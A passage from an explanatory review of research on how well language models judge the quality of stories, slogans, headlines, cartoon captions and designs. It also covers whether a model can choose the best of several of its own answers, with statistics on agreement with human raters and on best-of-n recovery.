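Translation may also have reduced the differences that readers saw between the stories. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose Italian read them in the model's wording.

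### How closely the scores followed the readers'

Favouring AI stories wouldn't prevent a judge from ranking human stories well. To test this, Tutone and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of stories:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

On the human stories, tau between the judge and the readers, corrected for ties, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.31 means the judge and the readers put about 66% of pairs in the same order, and 0.01 means they did so about half the time.

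Tutone and colleagues consider even the highest of these figures weak, but the readers' averages were noisy because each story received only about 2.2 ratings. Suppose that any two readers' ratings correlate at 0.1, roughly the agreement that Chakrabarty and colleagues found among general readers. If ratings follow a bell curve, a judge that perfectly predicted the average rating across all readers would reach a tau of only about 0.29 against this sample. If readers correlate at 0.3, it would reach about 0.49. The judge's 0.23 for creativity could be close to the best possible score or only about half of it. Its 0.01 for surprise is poor under either assumption, unless readers hardly agree at all about what is surprising.

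The judge also seemed to assess creativity differently from readers. Readers' creativity ratings correlated most strongly with their ratings of novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. Elaboration had the strongest correlation with the judge's creativity ratings, and surprise had none.

Tutone and colleagues also measured how predictable each text was to the judge, word by word. The less predictable the text, the lower the judge rated its originality and novelty, which is the reverse of what one might expect. This may reflect the same bias towards machine-written text, which is usually easier for a model to predict.

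Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, found a similar split between dimensions with stronger judges. Five people and seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the same 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. On average, the correlation between the models' scores and people's was about 0.40 for originality and 0.34 for elaboration, but only 0.07 for attractiveness. Showing the models sample ratings, having them vote or having them debate did not consistently improve the results.

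A judge may not need much taste to match people's ratings of elaboration. Modarres and colleagues counted the different words in each text, leaving out common ones such as "the", and the count correlated with people's elaboration ratings at 0.67. On the human-written texts, the count tracked those ratings better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their strongest judge overall, and the difference was statistically significant.

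The judges' scores also depended on how the question was worded. When Modarres and colleagues paraphrased their questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new scores for elaboration correlated with its old ones at only 0.36, so its scores are unlikely to agree closely with any reader's.

### Where judges do agree with people

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, October 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It used Gemma-3-12b-it, a small open model, as a judge, and checked it against people's labels for 100 stories. The paper reports that the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (91.6%).

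However, none of the labels concerned how good a story was. Four were basic checks of whether the story followed the prompt, was complete, was coherent and left out remarks such as "Here is your story". The other three were its genre, its tone and whether it relied mainly on description, action or dialogue. The judge matched people on genre 82.7% of the time, slightly more often than people matched each other, but it was less reliable than people on all four basic checks. The same model scored 66% on LitBench, so a model that can identify a story's genre can't necessarily predict which of two stories readers will prefer.

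High agreement on the basic checks is also easy to achieve when nearly every story passes. If people consider 97 of 100 stories coherent, a judge that calls every story coherent agrees with them 97% of the time.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also asked people to rate the quality of stories from three AI systems. Two systems averaged about 4.0 out of 5 and the third averaged 1.8. The automatic quality score, which came mostly from the judge, put the three in the same order. But the judge marked only 1.7% of the third system's stories as complete, so the comparison tested whether the score could separate finished stories from unfinished ones.

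*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence in the judges' favour because it concerns literary merit. In it, 26 professional writers read short passages and said whether each phrase was original, made sense and suited its context. Half of the passages in the main study came from fiction in *The New Yorker* and half from open models.

Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then tried to find the phrases the writers had marked. Saakyan and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of a model's picks that the writers had marked with the share of the writers' phrases that the model found. On original phrases, GPT-5 scored 41 out of 100, compared with about 10 for random picks. A score of 100 was unattainable because it would require predicting every writer's personal marks.

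The models were much worse at finding phrases that didn't work in context. GPT-5 scored 13.5, against 2.3 for random picks, and no model reached 20. One phrase that the writers thought didn't work, from a passage GPT-5 wrote, described a character speaking "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Models can also rate nonsense highly, which matters more once their ratings are used to choose which text to keep.

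Saakyan and colleagues next checked whether GPT-5's judgments of phrases predicted which whole passages experts preferred. They used 450 comparisons in which expert writers had chosen between two imitations of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a model. For each passage, they counted the phrases that GPT-5 labeled original and adjusted for length. For each unit by which one passage scored higher than the other, the odds that an expert preferred it were 1.88 times as high, enough to raise an even chance to about 65%. GPT-5's count of awkward phrases didn't predict the experts' choices.

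This is a real link between a judge and expert taste, but it may only reflect whether a human or an AI wrote each passage. Every comparison paired a human text with an AI text, and expert writers often prefer the human one. In the main study, the writers had also found creative phrases more often in human text. A count that tracked only that difference would therefore predict the experts' choices too, even if it were useless for choosing between two human passages.

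When Saakyan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 450 public votes between pairs of AI texts, the factor fell to 1.24 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop fits the less flattering explanation, but it could also have come from using public voters instead of experts.

### Why the results differ

The two models that took part in both of the large pairwise tests help to narrow down the causes.

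| Judge | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, English | WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% | 56.6% | 43.5% |

Judges may do worse when the texts are closer in quality. They could tell finished stories from broken ones, did fairly well on stories by different amateur writers, and did poorly on AI stories written for the same premise. But this can't explain the results in the table, because the annotators for WritingPreferenceBench saw large differences, giving the winning English texts an average of 2.9 out of 3 and the losing ones 1.6. The judges mostly failed to detect these differences or did not count them as differences in quality.

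Removing errors may have made the second test harder, as Ying and colleagues argue. They point out that reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, an older test that covers safety, facts and following instructions. But RewardBench differs from their test in many other ways, and they did not run the judges on the same writing with the faulty responses left in. LitBench also gives a reason to doubt this explanation. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of its pairs, they found that bad grammar and incoherence were not typical of the losing stories. Judges still reached 73% on LitBench, so they must detect something besides errors.

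The remaining differences are the raters and the instructions, which probably matter a great deal. Reddit voters rewarded twists and humour, while the annotators for WritingPreferenceBench worked from a rubric after eight hours of training. Language models are trained on large amounts of web text and may predict Reddit voters' preferences unusually well, especially when the prompt mentions Reddit.

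A reward model trained on one group's preferences also predicts another group's poorly. Fein and colleagues tried their best reward model, which had scored 78% on Reddit stories, on five other writing tests. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth, which came from the same collection of human and AI imitations that Saakyan and colleagues used.

The effect of a judge's age is harder to assess. Larger models generally did better on LitBench, but newer ones were not consistently better elsewhere. On WritingPreferenceBench, o3 did worse than the older Doubao-1.5-Pro, and in Saakyan and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed similarly. Tutone and colleagues used a single judge that was already dated, and they note that other models might be biased to a different degree. All of these judges now have successors, so the scores don't establish how well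 current models judge writing. Training can also improve a judge considerably, as the reward models on LitBench show.

### What models say makes writing good

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so we can read the reasons they give for a score. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) collected this reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 as it rated 30 texts from six tiers. Moëll had ranked the tiers by prestige, from famous novels through journalism and blogs to anonymous forum posts. The model placed 24 of the 30 texts in the right tier. This test is easier than the others, since few readers would confuse Toni Morrison's writing with a 4chan post.

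In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 gave more weight to signs of deliberate choice than to correctness. It scored clear, accurate news writing about 6 out of 10, and literary prose that took risks 9 or 10. It described high-scoring texts with words such as "controlled", "precise" and "evocative". Of the five qualities it scored, craft and depth showed the largest gaps between the top and bottom tiers. Voice showed the smallest, because even a forum post can have a distinctive voice.

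Fame may have influenced these scores. DeepSeek-R1 named the author or work in six of the 30 cases, all from the top two tiers. The four novels it recognised averaged 9.5, while the one it didn't, James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, received an 8. Moëll then wrote passages imitating the five novelists, with new characters and settings. Over five runs, these averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3. As Moëll acknowledges, the imitations were also less well written, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fame from that of quality.

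A model's stated reasons may not be the real reasons for its scores. Moëll tested this by weakening one feature at a time in five famous passages. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by only 0.4 points on average, even though DeepSeek-R1 had praised vocabulary in its reasoning. Simplifying the structure lowered them by 2.8 points, and making the voice generic lowered them by 2.3. The drop from a generic voice ranged from 5.7 points for Virginia Woolf to 0.4 for George Orwell.

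The scores therefore depended on the prose and not just on the author's name. But the study compared the model only with itself, so it doesn't show whether readers would have minded the same changes. Fein and colleagues compared judges' explanations with readers' choices and found that most features of an explanation had little to do with whether the verdict matched those choices. The main exception was plot. Judges agreed with the Reddit voters noticeably more often when their explanations discussed what happened in the story.

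## How well do they judge names, headlines, jokes and designs?

The evidence on these four kinds of work is uneven. Researchers can compare a model's choice of headline with the clicks of many thousands of readers, and its choice of cartoon caption with the votes of a large crowd. For designs, they have mostly measured whether a model can spot mistakes, and they have measured very little for names.

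### Names and slogans

Tests of whether a model can choose the best of several names seem to be rare. The two closest examples are small and concern technical labels instead of brands. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to name relations in logic rules. For example, "coauthors" is a good name for the relation between two researchers who have written the same paper. Each model suggested names in three separate runs and then chose its favourite. Four of the models and 14 people scored the suggestions as right, too general or wrong.

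The model judges mostly agreed with the people. Two of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Command R+, recognised the right names for two arithmetic relations that they had failed to name themselves. But Command R+ was the only model to suggest the right name for "is a divisor of", and none of the four judges, including Command R+, recognised it. They mostly took the relation to mean the reverse, "is divisible by". Unlike a bakery, these relations have correct names, so the study tests understanding more than taste.

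In *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026), Gutierrez, Huchard and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude name 28 groups of ingredients, pizzas and pizzerias. Both models ranked the same name first for 16 groups. Five people with experience in terminology unanimously accepted 11 of these names, such as "Takeaway Pizzeria", but mostly rejected the other five, such as "Pesto Pizza Pizzeria". Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that people will accept a name.

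Slogans have been studied slightly more. The University of Minnesota's *AI-generated ad slogans may rival those made by experts* describes two studies by Joe Redden, a professor of marketing. Redden had ChatGPT write several alternative taglines for each of 10 magazine ads by well-known brands. About 6,000 consumers rated how much they liked the resulting ads and said whether they would buy the product. The average ChatGPT tagline did worse than the original in nearly every product category, but the best one did nearly as well as the original and sometimes better.

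Consumers picked the best tagline, so the studies don't show that a model could have found it. They suggest that ChatGPT's taglines varied enough in quality to make selection worthwhile. The size of the benefit is less certain, because if the same ratings were used both to pick the winner and to score it, the winner's score would be partly luck.

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) used models to judge campaign ideas rather than slogans. Sixteen models answered briefs for 100 brands. Some briefs asked for an insight of under ten words, and others for a campaign idea of under 50 words, either ordinary or "wild". The 678 human judges, who work in advertising and marketing, compared 11,012 pairs of answers. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same pairs, each under three sets of instructions.

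Bhat and colleagues then ranked the 16 models by the professionals' votes and by each judge's votes. They compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The 27 correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. Bhat and colleagues describe them as typically 0.35 or lower, though 11 were higher.

The models' ranking often changed with the judge. Several judges put OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals as a whole put it near the middle, though those in the United States favoured it. GPT-4o's correlation with the professionals on insights also depended on its instructions, and was 0.17 under one set and 0.52 under another.

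Bhat and colleagues conclude that these judges should not select or rank models. That is sensible advice, but the low correlations don't establish that the judges had poor taste, because the professionals barely distinguished between the models themselves. The researchers turned the votes into a score for each model, such that:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

The best and worst models were only 0.45 apart, so the best would beat the worst 61% of the time. If the votes were spread evenly, each model took part in about 460 comparisons for each type of brief. Luck would then typically move its win rate by about two percentage points, enough to change the order of models this close together. With only 16 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Since the correlations compare whole rankings, they don't measure how often a judge and a professional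 preferred the same idea.

### Headlines

Headlines offer a better standard because publishers can test them in randomised experiments, which measure clicks and don't depend on a rater's or model's opinion. When a site shows each visitor one headline at random, the groups of visitors differ only by chance, so a difference in click rates that is too large for chance must come from the headline. If the site compared Monday's headline with Tuesday's, the difference might come from the day's news or from who visited.

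*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) describes A/B tests on people as "correct by design" and tests on a model's simulated responses as "correct only by assumption". On the Upworthy data, a model's raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect measured on people. Calibrating the responses against human data closed the gap, but verifying that the calibration holds for a new kind of headline requires testing it on people. The 39% doesn't measure how often a model chooses well, because a judge that understates every difference can still pick the right winner.

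Jung and An measured this directly. They took Upworthy tests from October 2014 onwards and selected the pair of headlines in each test whose click rates differed most clearly, which left 2,892 pairs. They compared asking a model to choose with training a model, or a simpler program, on the clicks from earlier tests.

| Method | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, asked | 53.7% |
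| Classifier based on words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs with answers | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Classifier based on sentence meaning | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks (best version) | 87.4% |

Opus 5.5 did far better than the students in Ye and colleagues' surveys, who scored close to chance on similar pairs. A current model can therefore predict an audience's choice of headline better than an individual reader can. But a simple classifier trained on clicks did slightly better than Opus 5.5, and a trained model small enough to run on a phone did much better. With longer reasoning and a majority vote over five answers, Opus 5.5 only matched the simple classifier on a subset of 600 pairs.

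One reason is that the models misjudged what attracts clicks. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose to headlines without one. When Jung and An tested the untrained Qwen3-8B, it favoured the headlines with question marks. Opus 5.5 favoured those without, but less than half as strongly as readers did. In one test, a headline about Batman that ended in "What gives?" drew clicks from 0.27% of views, while a plainer headline drew clicks from 1.20%. Both models picked the Batman headline.

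The pairs were also easier than an editor's real choice. About a third of the tests had no pair that qualified, and an editor usually has more than two headlines to choose from. When the two best trained models had to find the most clicked headline in a whole test, with about four options on average, they succeeded only 46% to 47% of the time. Noise in the clicks explains part of this failure. At a click rate of 1%, 3,000 views yield about 30 clicks, and luck typically moves that number by five or six, so the headline with the most clicks isn't always the best one. Because of the cost, Jung and An did not give the commercial judges this harder test.

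Some behaviour is hard for any judge to predict from text. Claude Sonnet correctly predicted which news article a reader would click 28.7% of the time, compared with 21.8% for guessing. Its score rose to 38.1% when it was given the reader's past clicks, about the same as a model trained on clicks. It scored 53.5% at predicting how long people watched short videos, and the trained model did little better at 55.9%.

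### Jokes

Most tests of humour use *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. Models do moderately well at choosing between two captions when one is far more popular than the other. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo had reached about 70% in earlier tests on pairs. o3 scored a similar 69% on the easier crowd task in Vural and colleagues' study.

To make the test harder, Kazemi and colleagues gave models ten captions and a written description of the cartoon. One caption came from the crowd's top ten, and the other nine ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th. GPT-4o did best, picking the popular caption 23% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20%, the reasoning model o3-mini 16% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 11%, compared with 10% for guessing.

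GPT-4o's score drops from 70% to 23% mostly because it has to choose among ten captions instead of two, not because the captions are closer in quality. If a judge scores each caption with independent, normally distributed errors and picks the better of two 70% of the time, it will pick the best of ten only about 26% of the time. With 200 questions, 23% is statistically indistinguishable from 26%. o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than this calculation predicts, so they were probably worse judges of captions.

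Captions closer in quality are harder to tell apart, but there is little evidence on how well models judge them. In Vural and colleagues' study, o3 did somewhat worse on pairs of finalists, which editors had already selected from thousands of entries. But that task used a different standard, so the narrower gap in quality may not be the only cause. Vural and colleagues add that o3 may have seen *New Yorker* material in training, in which case even these scores are too high.

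People's performance on such pairs varies too. Vural and colleagues' captionist often disagreed with the crowd on the closer pairs. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) tested five well-known people connected with the contest on pairs of captions ranked 1st and 1,000th, and 30th and 300th. The five agreed strongly with each other, and the most accurate was Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest. One captionist's low score is therefore a poor guide to how well experts can judge.

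### Designs

In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called AesEval-Bench to test ten models that can take images as input. They started with professional designs and made one to three random changes to each, such as moving an element, changing a font or altering a colour. Some changes did no harm, so human annotators voted on whether each changed design was flawed in a given respect. The 12 respects included alignment, contrast and legibility.

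The models had three tasks: to decide whether a design had a flaw, to choose the flawed region from a short list, and to draw a box around the flaw. GPT-5 did best on all three. It was right 72.5% of the time on the first task and 69.9% on the second. Averaging its scores within each group of criteria shows no consistent strength:

| Aspect of the design | Is there a flaw? | Which region? |
|---|---|---|
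| Layout | 75% | 64% |
| Colour | 61% | 72% |
| Typography | 74% | 78% |
| Graphics | 88% | 70% |

Colour was GPT-5's weakest area on the first task and its second strongest on the second. On the third task, the average overlap between its boxes and the correct ones was just under 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Two boxes of equal size with an overlap of 0.20 share only a third of their area. Models that reason before answering had no clear advantage. On the first task, o3 scored 71.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.7%, while the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 70.3%.

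Even GPT-5's 72.5% on the first task may be less impressive than it looks. When An and colleagues trained a small model only on flawed designs, it scored 20.7% on that task. If the model had simply learned to call everything flawed, only about a fifth of the correct answers were "flawed", and a judge that never reported a flaw would score about 79%, beating GPT-5. GPT-5 also reported flaws that weren't there. On the third task, it correctly left only 61% of the flawless designs unmarked.

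AesEval-Bench leaves out creativity and other highly subjective qualities, and it doesn't test whether a model can pick the better of two good designs. The closest study of that uses generated images, which have little to do with layout or typography. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images on several criteria. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.38 on aesthetics and 0.46 overall. PickScore, a much smaller model trained on human preferences, reached 0.50 overall.

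Only one person rated each pair, so individual quirks lower all of these correlations. The effect could be large, given how often the professional designers in Peng and colleagues' study disagreed. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also seemed to weigh the criteria differently from people. For instance, Claude's overall ratings closely followed whether an image contained the objects in the prompt, a criterion that had little to do with people's overall ratings.

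### The task or the options?

The headline and caption tests are similar enough to compare.

| Judge | Options | Guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Two headlines with clearly different click rates | 50% | 72% |
| o3 | Two captions, one in the top ten and one around 1,000th | 50% | 69% |
| o3 | Two finalist captions | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | Ten captions, one in the top ten and nine around 1,000th | 10% | 23% |

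Language models judge headlines and jokes about equally well when there are two options and people clearly prefer one. Their scores vary more within the caption contest than between the contest and the headlines. The selection of options they are given therefore explains much of the apparent difference between tasks.

The difference in quality between options can matter as much as the number of options. The judge in the earlier calculation picks the better of two captions 70% of the time. If the difference in quality between the captions were a quarter as large, the same judge would be right only about 55% of the time.

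Formatting differences between options can also give away the answer. Spangher and colleagues took the caption contest's finalists from the magazine and the other captions from a research platform. A simple classifier ranked a finalist above another caption 99.6% of the time because it had learned differences in formatting. After they removed these differences, the figure fell to 73.0%.

The task still makes some difference. On headlines, Opus 5.5 closed about 59% of the gap between guessing and the best model trained on clicks. On the Reddit stories in LitBench, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet closed just over 80% of the corresponding gap. Models may have learned more about what Reddit readers enjoy than about what makes people click. But Fein and colleagues chose the best of six prompts for each family of models, while Jung and An used one prompt for Opus 5.5. The tasks may therefore differ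 less than these figures suggest.

A baker choosing among ten names from one model probably faces the harder kind of choice, since all ten answer the same request. When Bhat and colleagues had each model answer the same brief ten times, Grok 3 Beta and two Llama models tended to repeat themselves. But Redden found that ChatGPT's best tagline was clearly better than its average one, so a good judge could still pick a better-than-average option.

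## Can a model pick the best of its own outputs?

A judge can look good overall just by recognising which prompts tend to get poor answers, as in the example of bakeries and undertakers. That doesn't help in best-of-n, where every candidate answers the same prompt.

### Four answers with the same score

Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (March 2026) gives an example in which four answers to one prompt are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and worth about 0.74 on average, the mean of the four values. A perfect judge would pick the answer worth 0.90. The judge that ties them achieves none of that improvement over a random pick, so its recovery is zero.

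Now suppose the same judge scores four answers to a harder prompt, and the quality of those answers is 0.30, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. It gives 80 points to every answer to the first prompt and 20 to every answer to the second. Across the eight answers, its scores correlate with quality at 0.96, but they can't help anyone choose an answer to either prompt.

Landesberg measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from the voting website Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). Each prompt had four ordinary answers: two from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge scored each answer alone, from 0 to 100, for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness.

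The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all the answers, but at only 0.27 within prompts. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Its recovery was 21.0%, so its picks missed almost four fifths of the possible gain.

The two correlations differ because most of the variation was between prompts, not between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the labels. Agreement within prompts therefore added only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06, to the overall correlation. If the judge had scored each prompt as a whole just as well but ranked the four answers to each prompt at random, the overall correlation would still have been 0.41.

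Easy comparisons can hide the problem further. The dataset had a fifth answer to each prompt, from a model told to be unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart.

Ties were part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. At least two answers almost always shared the top score, so the judge mostly ruled out weaker answers and left the final choice to chance. A finer scale alone probably wouldn't fix this. In Landesberg's simulation, restricting a judge to 20 values lowered its recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The real judge tied so often because it tended to give every answer to a prompt the same few scores.

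### Whose choices did the judge have to match?

These results have limited relevance to taste, because the prompts were general chat requests, and to how well a model judges its own work, because the judge was an OpenAI model that had not written any of the answers.

The reference labels probably didn't come from people either. Landesberg took them from an existing dataset. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe the same five sets of answers and say that GPT-5 scored each answer once. The 21.0% therefore seems to measure how well one model's picks do on another model's scores. GPT-5 might also have scored the same answer differently a second time. Such inconsistency would lower even an excellent judge's measured correlation, and with only one score per answer we can't tell by how much.

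It is also unclear which model was the judge. Landesberg names GPT-5, but in the earlier paper the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. If GPT-5 had supplied both the scores and the labels, the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would mean that its scores barely matched its own labels. In a separate test, GPT-4.1-nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, nearly the same as the main judge's. Landesberg also reports running the judge at a setting that, according to the earlier paper, GPT-5 did not offer. The main result may therefore describe a small model, though neither paper confirms this.

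### What a within-prompt correlation is worth

Under simple assumptions, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose the quality of the answers to a prompt follows a bell curve. Let O be an answer's quality, measured in standard deviations above the average for that prompt, and let the judge's score be:

S = ρO + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Here Z is noise that follows the same bell curve, and ρ is the within-prompt correlation. The factor √(1 − ρ²) keeps the standard deviation of the scores at 1.

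The judge picks the answer with the highest score. Write m for the average value of the highest of n draws from this bell curve. It is 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. The judge's top score is therefore m on average, but some of it is luck. An answer with score S has an expected quality of only ρS, so the judge's pick has an expected quality of ρm. A random pick has an expected quality of 0, and a perfect judge's pick has one of m. So:

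recovery = (ρm − 0) / (m − 0) = ρ

The recovery doesn't depend on the number of answers, but the gain does. A judge with a correlation of 0.27 gains 0.28 standard deviations by choosing from four answers and 0.48 by choosing from sixteen. A judge with a correlation of 0.47 would gain 0.48 from four. A baker with a poor judge can make up for it by generating many more names.

For the main benchmark, the formula predicted a recovery of 27%, and the actual recovery was 21%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and other departures from the bell curve. The formula was accurate to within about six percentage points for each of five judges that scored answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts.

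| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 did far better than the others. It may be a better judge, but if the labels came from GPT-5, it also had the advantage of being scored against its predecessor's labels. Llama 3.3 70B did worst, even though it had written three of the four answers to each prompt. Its low recovery isn't good evidence that models are worse at judging their own work, because it is only one model and was also the weakest judge by overall correlation.

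The formula doesn't always hold. In the separate test with GPT-4.1-nano, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2%. Anyone using a judge to choose outputs should therefore check its choices as well as its correlation.

### Scoring each answer or comparing pairs

If ties are the problem, making the judge compare two answers directly should help. Landesberg tried this in several ways.

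| Test | Judge, as named | Pointwise recovery | Pairwise recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of 4, 3,741 prompts, most pairs missing | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of 4, 100 prompts, all six pairs | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of 4, 40 prompts, all six pairs | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the best-of-2 test, pairwise judging cut ties from 60% to 4%. When the pointwise scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the pairwise verdicts were right 78.5% of the time. So the judge could often tell the answers apart even when it gave them the same score.

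The best-of-2 recoveries include 500 pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad, and these were almost impossible to misjudge. If both methods got them all right, leaving them out would lower recovery to about 15% for pointwise judging and 58% for pairwise. Both reported recoveries equal twice the judge's accuracy minus one, with ties counted as half right, so they seem to weight every pair equally. The other recoveries give more weight to pairs with a large difference in quality.

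Tests with four answers per prompt gave conflicting results. The largest favoured pairwise judging, but hardly any of its prompts had verdicts on all six possible pairs. In the two tests that had all six, pairwise judging did worse and used at least twice as much text. Both tests were small, so the worse results could be due to chance.

Another explanation is possible because it is unclear which model was the judge. If the pointwise scores in the first two rows came from GPT-4.1-nano and the pairwise verdicts from GPT-5, pairwise judging would look better partly because a stronger model did it. That would also explain why GPT-5's pointwise recovery was about 21% in those rows and almost 80% in the last one, though 40 prompts are too few to be sure.

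Another way to break ties is to ask the judge repeatedly and average its scores. On a sample of 500 prompts, the share with a tie for first place fell from 99% with one score per answer to 29% with five. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the judge's errors had causes other than ties.

### Four answers from a single model

The four answers in the main benchmark came from different models or instructions. People using best-of-n usually run one model several times, and those answers may be harder to tell apart. Landesberg tested this in a pilot with 24 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels.

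The overall correlation was 0.70, which most people would consider good, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29. The judge picked the best answer 27.4% of the time, and recovery was 2.2%.

A recovery of 2.2% suggests that the selection was almost worthless, but 24 prompts are too few to establish that. Under the bell-curve assumptions, luck would typically move recovery by about 17 percentage points in a test this small, so the result is consistent with both no recovery and a recovery of 30%. This test is closer to the baker's situation than the main benchmark is, but the judge was again a different model from the writer, so the pilot still doesn't show whether a model can choose among its own outputs.

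### Choosing among one's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this, mostly on questions with an answer key. Fourteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo, each wrote several answers to every question and then picked the best of their own. The researchers compared the quality of these picks with that of a random answer from the same set.

The models' picks were hardly better than random ones. For three of the OpenAI and Meta models, the percentages of correct answers were:

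| Model | Maths, random → own pick | Trivia, random → own pick | Truthfulness, random → own pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |

Jiang and colleagues found a statistically reliable improvement in only two of 56 tests across all models and tasks. Both improvements were on trivia, and the larger was 3.2 percentage points. A fourth task, MT-Bench, included open-ended requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers out of 10. On average, the models' picks scored 0.06 points lower than random picks.

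This is the closest support for the selection claim, that a model's own pick is no better than a random one, but it is weaker than 54 failures out of 56 might suggest. A test that finds no reliable improvement doesn't prove there was none. The strongest models improved slightly on nearly every task, and GPT-4 Turbo had little room to improve on mathematics. Jiang and colleagues also deliberately made the models write fairly predictable answers, and no judge can help when a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong. The paper doesn't report how well a perfect judge would have done, so we can't calculate recovery.

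When the researchers replaced a model's wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, the model's picks became much better than random ones. Picks in mathematics also improved after they multiplied or divided wrong answers by 100. The models could reject absurd answers but often could not reject plausible ones of their own. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that filtering a model's trivia answers by its own verdicts barely helped.

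Training may also affect how well a model picks among its own outputs. Most language models learn to predict the next piece of text. Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 first learned partly by filling in missing passages, and the answers they picked from their own outputs scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher than randomly picked ones on trivia and truthfulness. But these models also learned from different data, so the training method may not be the cause.

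### Answering questions and marking answers

Other studies compare how well a model answers questions with how well it marks answers to them. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 905 trivia questions in December 2023. GPT-4 got 88% of the questions right but correctly marked only 80% of other models' answers. GPT-3.5 was also worse at marking than at answering, while Google's PaLM-2 was better at marking.

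Those percentages aren't directly comparable, because a judge that approves everything scores well when most answers are right. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how well each model would have done by approving everything.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Answers marked correctly | If it had approved every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 64% |
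| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 71% |

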